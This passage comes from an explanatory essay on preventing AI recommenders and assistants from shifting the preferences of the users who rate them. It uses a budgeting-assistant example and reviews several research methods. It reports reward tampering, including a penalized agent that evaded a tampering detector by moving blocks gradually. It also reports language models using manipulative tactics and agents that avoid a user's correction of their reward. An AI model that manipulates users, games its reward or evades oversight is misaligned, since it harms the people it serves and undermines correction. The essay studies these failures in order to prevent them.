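where u^rnd stands for her preferences under random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. (The pseudocode in the appendix adds the distance, but the text subtracts it, which is the version that makes sense.) Engagement also appears inside D, so if ν₁ + ν₂ is less than 1, maximizing this is the same as maximizing

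Σ_t E[r̂_t(u_t^π) + ν₁′ r̂_t(u_0, π) + ν₂′ r̂_t(u_t^rnd, π)]

for suitable weights ν₁′ and ν₂′. The last two terms score the items she picked under π by her initial and her natural preferences. The experiments give all three terms equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. So the "penalty" amounts to adding two judges whom the recommender can't influence.

### What the penalty did in simulation

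The researchers tested the method on simulated users because a real person's preferences can't be observed directly to check the estimates. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value reaches its maximum of 1 when it points the same way as the user's preferences. Users' preferences start at around 130°. Users expect future slates to look like the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that will let them enjoy what they expect to see, a rule adapted from a theory in economics. A recommender that keeps showing one kind of item can therefore make users like it.

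The designers also built in a reason to shift preferences. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Consistent users engage more, so a recommender gains by moving users to 270°. Under random recommendations, users mostly drift towards 80° instead.

The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories, each with 10 steps, from recommenders that behaved partly at random. The researchers used 7,500 to train the user model and the rest to check it. They then trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders, with and without the penalty. In this first test, they trained and scored the recommenders using the simulated users' true preferences. The scores below are averages over 1,000 trajectories.

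| Value of the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items its users ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. It also cut engagement by about 30%, to less than the myopic recommender got without a penalty. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising probably wouldn't consider it slight.

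The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize this same combined score, so it isn't surprising that the penalized recommender won with 16.05. The score shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that users were better off, because the experiment has no separate measure of their well-being. The plots show users' preferences moving less towards 270°, but judging that to be good requires accepting the same two baselines.

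The unpenalized myopic recommender had no incentive to change people for the sake of later rewards, yet it moved their preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon recommender, though less far. Its items were worth 5.71 under users' changed preferences but only 1.99 under their original ones. A penalty can address side effects like these, which myopia does not prevent.

D can also be negative, so it isn't a true distance. For the penalized long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which means that users would have enjoyed the recommendations more with their old preferences than with their new ones. The objective counts this as a bonus.

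In practice a developer would have only the learned user model. The researchers trained the penalized recommender in a simulator based on that model, and it still scored 15.52 under the true dynamics, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized one trained the same way. The learned model was less reliable for scoring, since it gave the unpenalized recommender from the table 8.91 instead of 6.33, though this was still below the penalized one's score. A developer who used the model to choose between the two would have chosen correctly, but one who set a pass mark of 8 would have approved the unpenalized recommender.

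### The penalty applied to the budgeting assistant

Suppose the budgeting company could measure how much a user's leniency had shifted and subtracted λ points from her later rating for every point of shift in either direction. The signed version of this penalty, in the last column, uses D from the 2022 paper, which is her present rating minus the rating her original self would have given.

| What the assistant does | Later rating | Shift | Score, penalizing any shift | Score, using D |
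|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Glosses over problems | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowers her standards | 7 | +3 | 7 − 3λ | 7 − 3λ |
| Teaches her to judge better | 5 | −2 | 5 − 2λ | 5 + 2λ |

Once λ exceeds 1/3, the assistant scores higher by doing the work than by lowering her standards. A developer wouldn't need to know that threshold in advance, because the table gives the shift in rating points, so λ = 1 cancels any gain from making her more lenient, however large the shift.

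A penalty on any shift in the user's preferences never leads the assistant to teach her, even though teaching has the best outcome by her original standards. Teaching raises her standards, which lowers her rating of the assistant, and the penalty lowers its score further.

Under D, the assistant gets credit for making her stricter, and teaching scores highest once λ exceeds 1/2. At λ = 1, her present rating cancels out and the score is the outcome judged by her original standards. This is the initial-reward objective, which works well here only because her original standards were sound.

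### What counts as natural

A platform can at least simulate random recommendations, but they aren't neutral, because a random selection from a catalogue full of celebrity gossip is mostly gossip. The simulation avoids this problem by spreading its content evenly around the circle.

The baseline is harder to define for an assistant, because a chatbot that gave random replies would be a poor substitute for having no chatbot. In their later paper on dynamic reward MDPs, Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline but admit that inaction can be hard to define in practice. The woman with the budget might have struggled on alone, asked her sister, or used a rival assistant, and her standards would have developed differently in each case. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison depends on the setting. An educational system, for example, might be held accountable for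 how its pupils differ from those of a human tutor.

Natural change can also be bad for people. If someone is sliding into a gambling addiction, a penalty for departing from the path they would have followed without the assistant would discourage the assistant from helping. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline isn't adequate where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

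### Whether behaviour reveals preferences

Penalising changes in users' preferences requires an estimate of those preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say that commercial recommenders mostly infer preferences from behaviour, because ratings have proved less useful for predicting what users do. The same behaviour can be consistent with several different preferences.

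Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In their own model, for example, choices depend on the user's consistency, β, and preference vector, u, only through their product. A user who likes gardening videos twice as much therefore behaves just like one who has become twice as consistent in picking them. The simulation removes this ambiguity by giving every preference vector length 1, but this leaves out the possibility that a user's tastes become stronger, as real tastes can.

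They also assume that the developer knows the choice model. Existing methods for learning both the choice model and how preferences change require assumptions that the researchers thought unrealistic for people, such as knowing how many variables make up a user's internal state. The estimates remained fairly good when the researchers deliberately used a somewhat wrong choice model, and larger errors in the model led to worse predictions of choices. A developer can therefore reject bad choice models by checking their predictions, but can't use this check to decide between two models that predict choices equally well and disagree about preferences.

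Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related limit for cognitive bias. Their user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. A user with a *static bias* perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. (This u is a number, not a preference vector.) An option with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

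uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes half her failures for successes, so that u = 1 and v = 0.5. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at the apparent rates makes choices with the same probabilities. No method that uses only the choices can therefore do better than guessing which of the two users made them, however many choices are recorded.

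The theorem concerns biased perception, not changed preferences, but the budgeting company faces a similar difficulty. A user who counts half her missed savings targets as good enough may act just like one who meets more of them. Unlike the observer in the theorem, the company may be able to see her bank balance, which would show how well she did but not how she now judges it.

*Confirmation bias*, in which people discount failures more the more strongly they expect success, is easier to detect if the observer can intervene. Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user learns to avoid that option, but a biased user who was already confident enough keeps choosing it. They prove that a finite number of failures is enough to tell these users apart to any required accuracy, and leave open whether passive observation could ever do so. The test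 can fail to detect a static bias. If v is 0, for example, the biased user sees every forced failure correctly and reacts as an unbiased user would.

A budgeting company should not make its customers miss payments to learn how they judge success. It could run a milder experiment by varying what it shows them, such as invented accounts of other people's finances. Developers who want to know whether users have changed will probably have to run experiments, because logs alone may not show this.

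### Scoring by natural preferences, or forbidding influence

The 2022 method combines present, initial and natural preferences. A developer could rely on natural preferences alone. The *natural-shift objective*, as Carroll and colleagues define it for a DR-MDP, maximizes

E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. At each step, the judge is an average of the evaluative states the person might have been in without the system, weighted by their probabilities.

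This avoids some of the lock-in that comes from using initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, he would return to his original preferences as soon as the system did nothing. Only the first step is therefore judged by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist. Later steps are judged by his original preferences, so the system soon stops showing him conspiracy theories.

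The objective can still reward harmful influence. Derek would go on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so an objective based on his natural preferences rewards the assistant for talking him into a life he will hate. The objective can also reward clickbait. In the earlier example, a trusting reader values clickbait at 8 and news at 5. If she would have stayed trusting without the recommender, the objective keeps using those values even after she has lost her trust. The recommender then serves clickbait at every step, because her loss of trust no longer lowers its reward.

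The *constrained objective* forbids influence outright. It maximizes real-time reward, but only among policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

The person's evaluative state must develop with the same probabilities as if the system had done nothing. This constraint rules out influence, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only optimal policy under it is to do nothing. In the budgeting table, doing the work satisfies it because the shift is exactly 0. A real user who got her debts under control would almost certainly come to expect something different of herself, so a strict reading of the constraint would forbid helping her.

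Both objectives also give up on helping people to develop better preferences than they would have reached on their own.

### Asking users which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that penalties of this kind don't account for whether the user welcomes the change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film, for example, and wish she didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like mushrooms would change his preferences in a way he would be grateful for.

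People also care how their preferences change. Most are happy to develop new tastes through experience or study, but object if someone else alters their tastes without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about content so that they can avoid a reaction they don't want. The system could also show her the preferences it has inferred so that she can correct mistakes, such as a love of 1970s musicals inferred from one unusual weekend.

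They make the same complaint about path-specific objectives, which stop a system from using changes in the user to gain reward. In their view, "Causal analysis alone won't cut it" because it can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

Asking seems right in the budgeting case. In March the woman would probably agree to learn how to judge a financial plan and refuse to have her standards lowered. The company could then penalize the assistant only for lowering her standards. But that penalty alone wouldn't make the assistant teach her, since teaching would still earn 5 and doing the work would earn 6. The company would also have to reward the change she agreed to, with more than half a point for each point of shift.

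Consent also depends on accurately predicting how a reply will affect her, which is the hardest part of the 2022 method to apply to real people. How the company asks for consent matters too. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the options. An assistant that worded its own consent questions could probably get the answers it needed.

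Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could change users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable, so this should be harder. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. Months of intimate conversation probably fall between the two. Before a user starts using the assistant, a company could reduce the risk by recording what she wants to become. She should be able to revise that record later, but any revision would raise the same doubt about whether the assistant had influenced her.

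### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on influence instead of a price for it. At each time t, it compares the user's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is the total *influence budget*. The paper describes δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the user can be from the baseline at any one time, no matter how quickly she got there.

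Suppose the budgeting assistant shifts her leniency steadily over 12 weeks, and the distance is the size of the shift. Lowering her standards by 3 points produces weekly gaps of 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 3, which add up to 19.5. Teaching her, which ends at −2, uses 13. A budget of 15 would therefore allow the teaching and forbid the full set of reminders. But it would also allow milder reminders that added about 2.3 points by the end. If her outcome stayed at 4, she would then give a rating of 6.3, which is still higher than doing the work would earn. Here the budget separates the two kinds of influence only by size, and it gives the assistant no reason to choose the better one.

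The sum also depends on timing, because it counts a lasting change again every week. A one-point shift in the first week uses 12 points of the budget, while the same shift in the last week uses 1. An assistant that learned this would save its influence for just before the rating, when it is most valuable. Restraining the assistant would then depend mostly on the limit δ_max.

The influence budget is one of five constraints in the paper. Another, *epistemic integrity*, requires that the expected error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences not grow. This would rule out many cases of glossing over problems. A third, *reflective endorsement*, limits how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. A user whose standards had been lowered would easily meet this limit, so the constraint needs the influence budget alongside it. The paper leaves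 B, δ_max, the distance and the baseline for others to choose, and acknowledges that these choices involve value judgments.

### What a developer would have to measure

To apply any of these methods to an assistant, the developer would first need a measure of users' standards that is separate from their ratings of the assistant. The developer could again use a fixed set of written cases, which users would rate at the start and after three months. Each case would describe what an adviser did and how the client's finances turned out, so that false beliefs about the outcome couldn't affect users' ratings. If these cases captured only a third of the real shift, a penalty with λ = 1 would work like one with λ = 1/3, and lowering users' standards would score the same as doing the work.

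The developer would also need a comparison group. It could make some randomly chosen applicants wait three months for the assistant and have them rate the same cases. It would have to keep following people who stopped using the assistant. Many of those waiting would use another chatbot, so the comparison would show the assistant's effect relative to the alternatives rather than to using no AI.

Averages could hide serious manipulation of a few users. Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to manipulate the 2% of users who reward manipulation while treating everyone else well. If those 2% became 3 points more lenient, the average shift would be only 0.06 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the rule of thumb used earlier implies that detecting this shift would take almost 18,000 people in each group. The expected preferences in the influence budget have the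 same weakness if a company calculates them over all its users. The company would need to look at the largest individual shifts, or at groups it has reason to consider vulnerable.

To use a penalty in training, the developer must also work out which replies caused the shift. This is harder for an assistant, which can say almost anything, than in the 2022 simulation, which had 36 directions of preference and recommenders that chose from six kinds of slate. The developer would have to vary replies at random, train a model of their long-term effects, and hope that the model still worked for a new assistant whose conversations differed from those in the data. This is a reason to use the measurements first to decide whether to release a version, because the company then only has to compare whole assistants.

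Once the measurement became part of the reward, the assistant would also gain from any influence the measurement missed. For example, a user might judge the written cases as strictly as before but judge her own assistant more leniently because she has grown fond of it. A developer could keep a second set of measurements out of training, including some about the assistant itself, and check whether the two sets still agreed.

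## Objectives that ignore the effect on the user

A penalty method still bases the reward on the user's changed judgment, then subtracts an amount for the change, so the developer has to measure the change and decide how much to subtract. Other methods calculate the reward so that the assistant gains nothing by changing the user. In the diagram of the rated assistant, they remove the path A → Θ → R, which runs from the assistant's behaviour through the user's evaluative state to her rating. Researchers designed most of these methods for agents that might tamper with their own reward function, and they disagree about how well the methods work when the reward depends on a person.

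### Scoring plans by the present reward function

At time k, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent plans to maximize

R(S_{k+1}; ρ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; ρ_m),

where ρ_t again stands for the reward function's settings at time t. If the agent can change the settings, it can raise this sum without doing the task. Under *current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2007 proposal by Schmidhuber, it maximizes

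R(S_{k+1}; ρ_k) + … + R(S_m; ρ_k)

instead. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the predictions with the function it has now, so rewriting tomorrow's function adds nothing to the score.

The agent may still have another reason to protect its reward function. Its later actions will depend on the function's settings at that time, so an agent that takes this into account has an incentive to keep the settings as they are now. This incentive follows the path A₁ → ρ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user who would correct its reward function and keeps collecting rocks. A budgeting assistant of this kind would have an incentive to stop the woman from rethinking what she wants.

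Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function. It plans as if the current one will govern all its later actions, which removes this path too. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and it collects diamonds as intended. But it can't prepare for a correction, so it may carry rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out.

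Both designs assume that the reward function scores states of the world and not its own future settings. They also assume that the function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The design whose agent considers future changes also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world will develop.

Privacy is plausible for a program on a computer, but a user's standards affect what she does. If the assistant frightens the woman into wanting to save every penny, her bank balance will grow, which is a better outcome by her March standards. Judging the outcome by those standards therefore leaves the path A → Θ → O → R open.

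### Inferring what the user intended

Some designs let an agent plan for changes in its instructions without trying to influence them. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward, R(S_t; ρ\*), which it never observes, and treats what the user says and does as evidence about ρ\*. Its actions can't affect ρ\*, so it has nothing to gain from trying to change what the user intended. It does benefit from better evidence, so in the grid it goes straight to the user. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might also interrogate people forcefully.

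The proof assumes that the evidence doesn't affect the world or the reward, and that the user's intention has no other influence on how the world develops. The developer must also specify how the evidence relates to the intention, because an agent that never observes ρ\* can't learn this from data. A developer might assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, but ratings the agent influenced may not fit that assumption. If the budgeting assistant took the woman's June ratings to reflect her March standards, it would treat a lenient 7 as evidence of good service.

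The *counterfactual* design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that she would then have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds. For a budgeting assistant, the safe policy might be to answer factual questions and offer no opinions. The assistant would then aim to satisfy the standards the woman would have had in June under that policy. Its real conversations can't alter those standards.

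This design relies on the same three assumptions as the agent that considers future changes, and on accurate predictions of how people's standards develop. It can also ignore a change of mind that the user is right to make. Suppose the assistant's argument about interest rates persuades her to pay off her credit card before she saves. She wouldn't have heard that argument under the safe policy, so the assistant would keep working towards savings.

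### Agents that avoid asking

The condition that both designs aim to satisfy comes from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A process for learning a reward function is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle which function is right, and the agent's actions only help it find out those facts. If h is the history of actions and observations and μ is a possible environment, then

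P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent can affect P(μ | h), its beliefs about which environment it is in, but not P(R | μ).

A weaker condition is that the agent's choice of policy doesn't change, on average, which reward function it learns. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *unriggable* and show that it can still go wrong. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. With either choice, there is a ½ chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still switches because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

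Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a child who chooses a career by moving through a small grid. Reaching the money earns 10 if banking is the right career, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is, and each step subtracts 0.1. The ordinary agent gives the two careers equal weight until it first asks a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if it went to her, which they count as the correct one.

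| What the parents would say | Reward the ordinary agent expects | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother would say "banker", the ordinary agent walks over to ask her, although it already knows her answer, because only an actual answer makes the money worth the full 10. When both parents would say "doctor", it goes straight for the money without asking. When every combination is equally likely, it asks the father because he is nearer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree, which is half the time.

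A budgeting assistant that works towards whatever goal the user names at a monthly check-in could go wrong in similar ways. It might postpone the check-in while her current goal is easy, or hold it just after payday. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the agent can almost certainly rig it. This is a problem for the budgeting assistant because its user should be free to change her mind.

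### Rating a reply that the assistant didn't send

With *decoupled approval*, the method Uesato and colleagues tested in their room of apples and movable blocks, the agent can still corrupt its feedback, but the corruption doesn't reinforce the action that caused it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, k. Training then adjusts the probability of k only.

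Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of k in state s, and let c be the amount by which the agent's real action has inflated the feedback. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last factor is always zero, so the inflation has no effect on average. For example, a reassuring reply might put the woman in a good mood and add a point to the next rating she gives. But the assistant draws the rated reply separately, so the extra point goes to whichever reply it draws and gives the reassuring one no advantage.

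In the main task, the agent collects small apples and then unlocks a door to reach a large one. Uesato and colleagues measured how often each agent tampered and how much true reward it earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
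| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval methods differ only in decoupling, which cut tampering from 18% to 6%. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from giving approval one step at a time. An agent trained on approval of its own actions moved blocks that it came across but didn't go looking for them. The results are averages of only two training runs. The supervisor was also a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so its approval was much more reliable than a person's would be.

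The penalty failed even though the detector had earlier caught every case of tampering by an agent it wasn't trained on. During training, the penalized agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. This supports removing the incentive to tamper where possible, instead of punishing tampering based on a measurement.

The proof for decoupled approval requires the corruption to add the same amount to the rating of every possible query. In the budgeting table, lowering the woman's standards adds 3 points to any outcome, which meets this requirement. But if she comes to want an assistant that leaves her spending alone, her ratings of reassuring replies will rise more than her ratings of blunt ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails for actions that raise their own ratings in this way. They suspect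 the method could still work if such actions are rare enough, but they don't prove it.

Text causes another difficulty because a user has to read a reply to judge it, whereas a robot's supervisor can judge a proposed action before the robot carries it out. If the user is the rater, she sees even the replies that are counted as unsent.

### Giving her evaluative state its natural value

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents many of these methods as versions of one idea. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, because a developer shouldn't decide which beliefs to reward.

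The developer chooses a *default action*, ā, as a point of comparison, along with a policy that the agent will follow afterwards. To score another action, a, the developer uses a modified model of the world. In this model, a has its usual effects on everything except Z, which develops as it would have after ā. The score is

U(a, Z_ā),

the utility that results from a when Z takes its natural values. An ordinary objective would use U(a, Z_a), which includes whatever a does to Z.

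In the modified model, no arrow leads into Z from the agent's action or from any part of S that the action affects, so no directed path runs from the action through Z to the reward. By the graphical test, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The developer can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how people usually change, or by keeping Z as it is now. Even a poor estimate removes the incentive if the agent's action can't affect it, though a poor estimate may lead the agent to serve the user badly.

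Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge him into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If the agent's score treats the man as still on the path, barging gains it nothing, and it goes the long way round. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes in the delicate state that have already happened. (It doesn't stop to help him, since nothing in its reward covers that.)

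For the budgeting assistant, the delicate state is the woman's evaluative state. If she judges by her original standards, the score for each way of acting equals its outcome value in the table, as it did under the signed penalty with λ = 1. Teaching her again scores highest, with 7 compared with 6 for doing the work.

That result takes the outcomes as given. Suppose that 2 of the 7 points for teaching come from better decisions the woman makes because she now expects more of herself. The full method removes every effect of her changed state, including its effect on her finances, so teaching would score 5 and doing the work would score higher. The developer could restore the 2 points by holding her standards fixed only where they enter the rating. But the credit for teaching and the credit for frightening her into saving both run along A → Θ → O → R, so a developer who wants to reward only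 one of them needs more than the path to distinguish them.

### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty through good recommendations. The recommenders still learned to predict clicks as usual. The researchers changed only the score that population-based training used to decide which recommenders to copy.

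They calculated this score in three ways, as if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, had developed under random recommendations, or had followed a rule by which each user came to like her favourite topic slightly more at each step. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training. The random baseline worked marginally better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and the calculation added less than 15% to training time. The paper shows the drift only in graphs and gives no single figure for the reduction. For an assistant, the closest equivalent would be to correct an A/B test by scoring each version on the ratings its users would have given with their natural standards.

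Users' interests still drifted because the simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift in the end.

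An agent with no incentive to change a user may still change her as a side effect, because it has no incentive to avoid doing so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not from fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences in many directions. But they also describe a case where stability fails because the articles that most interest a reader happen to radicalize her.

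A budgeting assistant could cause the same kind of harm. Suppose people stick to a plan longer when their weekly summary is cheerful, and months of cheerful summaries teach them to expect less. The assistant would earn its reward from the better finances, and the fall in standards would be a side effect that doesn't reduce that reward. If the developer updates the natural values to match the user's current state before each reply, later replies only have to satisfy the lower standards. Using the user's March standards throughout prevents this but brings back the lock-in of the initial-reward objective.

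### Whether the remedies carry over to users

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering can't be applied to recommenders. The proofs for direct learning, the counterfactual design and the agent that considers future changes all assume that the hidden settings carry no information about what happens next. Recommenders violate this assumption because their state is a record of clicks, which depend on the user's hidden interests. If a developer removed all information about those interests from the record, the system would have nothing to learn from.

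This shows only that the proofs don't apply, not that the designs would fail in practice. Everitt and colleagues explain that when the assumption is false, an agent might change its reward function to learn something useful about the world from the user's reaction, which is a different motive from making her more lenient. The objection is also weaker against path-specific objectives, because Farquhar and colleagues explicitly allow the delicate state to affect the rest of the world. Their method needs a causal model that predicts what would happen if that state took its natural value.

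Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that the agent that ignores future changes doesn't need the assumption they criticize. If this agent were a recommender, it would use an explicit model of the reader's preferences made at the start, and it would be rewarded for the engagement this model predicts instead of for real clicks. They object that the model goes out of date. If a reader takes up politics for her own reasons, the system will keep showing her very little of it. Updating the model from her new clicks would fix this, but it would also add any interests the system had induced. The developer would have to separate natural changes from induced ones, which the penalties in the last section also require.

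A causal model of a user is hard to check. The developer must decide which variables it contains, which of them are delicate and how each affects the others. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, for effects lasting more than one step, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect without further assumptions. For example, the company can't observe the same woman both receiving three months of advice and keeping the standards she would have had without it.

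In June, the woman can only give a rating by her June standards. To find out what she would have said by her March standards, the company needs a model that converts one rating into the other. It could train the model on new users' ratings, but none of those users has yet lived on a budget for three months. The conversion would be least reliable for the users the assistant had changed most.

### Raters who never met the assistant

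A company could avoid predicting a hypothetical rating by getting ratings from people who have never talked to the assistant, like the independent adviser who could oversee a MONA agent. The company could show them only an account of the woman's finances in March and June, so that the assistant couldn't sway them through its chats. Then neither her changed standards nor anything misleading the assistant had told her would directly affect the rating.

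If a company keeps some applicants waiting as a comparison group, they could also serve as raters, because the assistant hasn't influenced their standards. The company would have to keep recruiting new raters, since applicants become unsuitable once they start using the assistant.

Uesato and colleagues mention a related arrangement for question-answering systems, the *counterfactual oracle* proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke. The developer trains the system only on feedback about answers that no supervisor ever sees, so the system can't earn reward through an answer's effect on its reader. This suits questions whose answers the developer can check automatically, such as how much next month's electricity bill will be, but not questions about how someone should live.

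Outside raters don't know what the woman wants. They might give low ratings for slow repayments when she has chosen to spend the money on visits to her mother. An assistant trained on their ratings would learn to serve the average rater, and it would still get higher ratings by talking her out of the visits. Giving the raters her own account of her priorities would help, but an account she writes in June may reflect what the assistant has taught her to want.

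### Standards recorded in advance

She could instead record her priorities before she first uses the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues explain the principle with the example of a developer who tells an agent to maximize the reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write it itself. The developer could also tell the agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written if the developer had never turned the agent on. The agent can't influence that reward either, but it has to work out what the reward would have been.

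In March, the woman might write that she wants to pay off the card by December, save £50 a month and keep visiting her mother. Raters could compare her June accounts with this list, and the assistant would gain nothing directly by reminding her that nobody her age saves. The method works best for goals that she can state and others can check, and much less well for judging whether an assistant was kind or gave her the right amount of independence.

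The assistant could also meet the written goals in ways she would hate, such as by making her so anxious about money that she stops going out. Her list would have to rule this out, but she can't foresee every case. If the company lets her revise the list, the assistant can gain reward by influencing her revisions. One compromise would be to let revisions guide the assistant's advice immediately but keep them out of its training reward until an independent adviser has discussed them with her. The assistant would then have to persuade two people, although the adviser might miss some of its influence.

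### Testing these objectives on language models

The experiments above used small grids, a room of apples and a simple simulated news service. Language models are easier to instruct than the agents in those experiments, so a developer might try telling a model to disregard its effect on the user's opinions. Two sets of tests from 2026 suggest that instructions can change how a model influences people but are a poor substitute for changing its incentives.

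*CogManip* (2026) added goals to DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions, such as steering the user towards an option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. The goals changed the model's mix of manipulative tactics and could push it towards less visible, emotional ones. Instructions that stressed compliance tended to reduce the most serious manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared several frontier models on six tasks. In an inbox-sorting task, stating an incentive in the prompt had no effect, as predicted. Incentives did affect behaviour in bargaining and committee tasks, where they were built into the task structure. A model's behaviour when told that it gains nothing by changing the user is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if its training gave it no reward for doing so.

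A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations with different rewards. Simulated users like those of Williams and colleagues would make this much easier, because researchers can reset them. For the first copy, researchers could restore a user's original description after many turns with the assistant, show her an accurate account of the outcome, and then ask for her rating. The second copy would train on ratings from the user as the conversation had left her. If both copies lowered users' standards equally often, the cause would have to be a side effect or a gain that came through the users' own actions, because changed standards could not directly raise the first copy's ratings.
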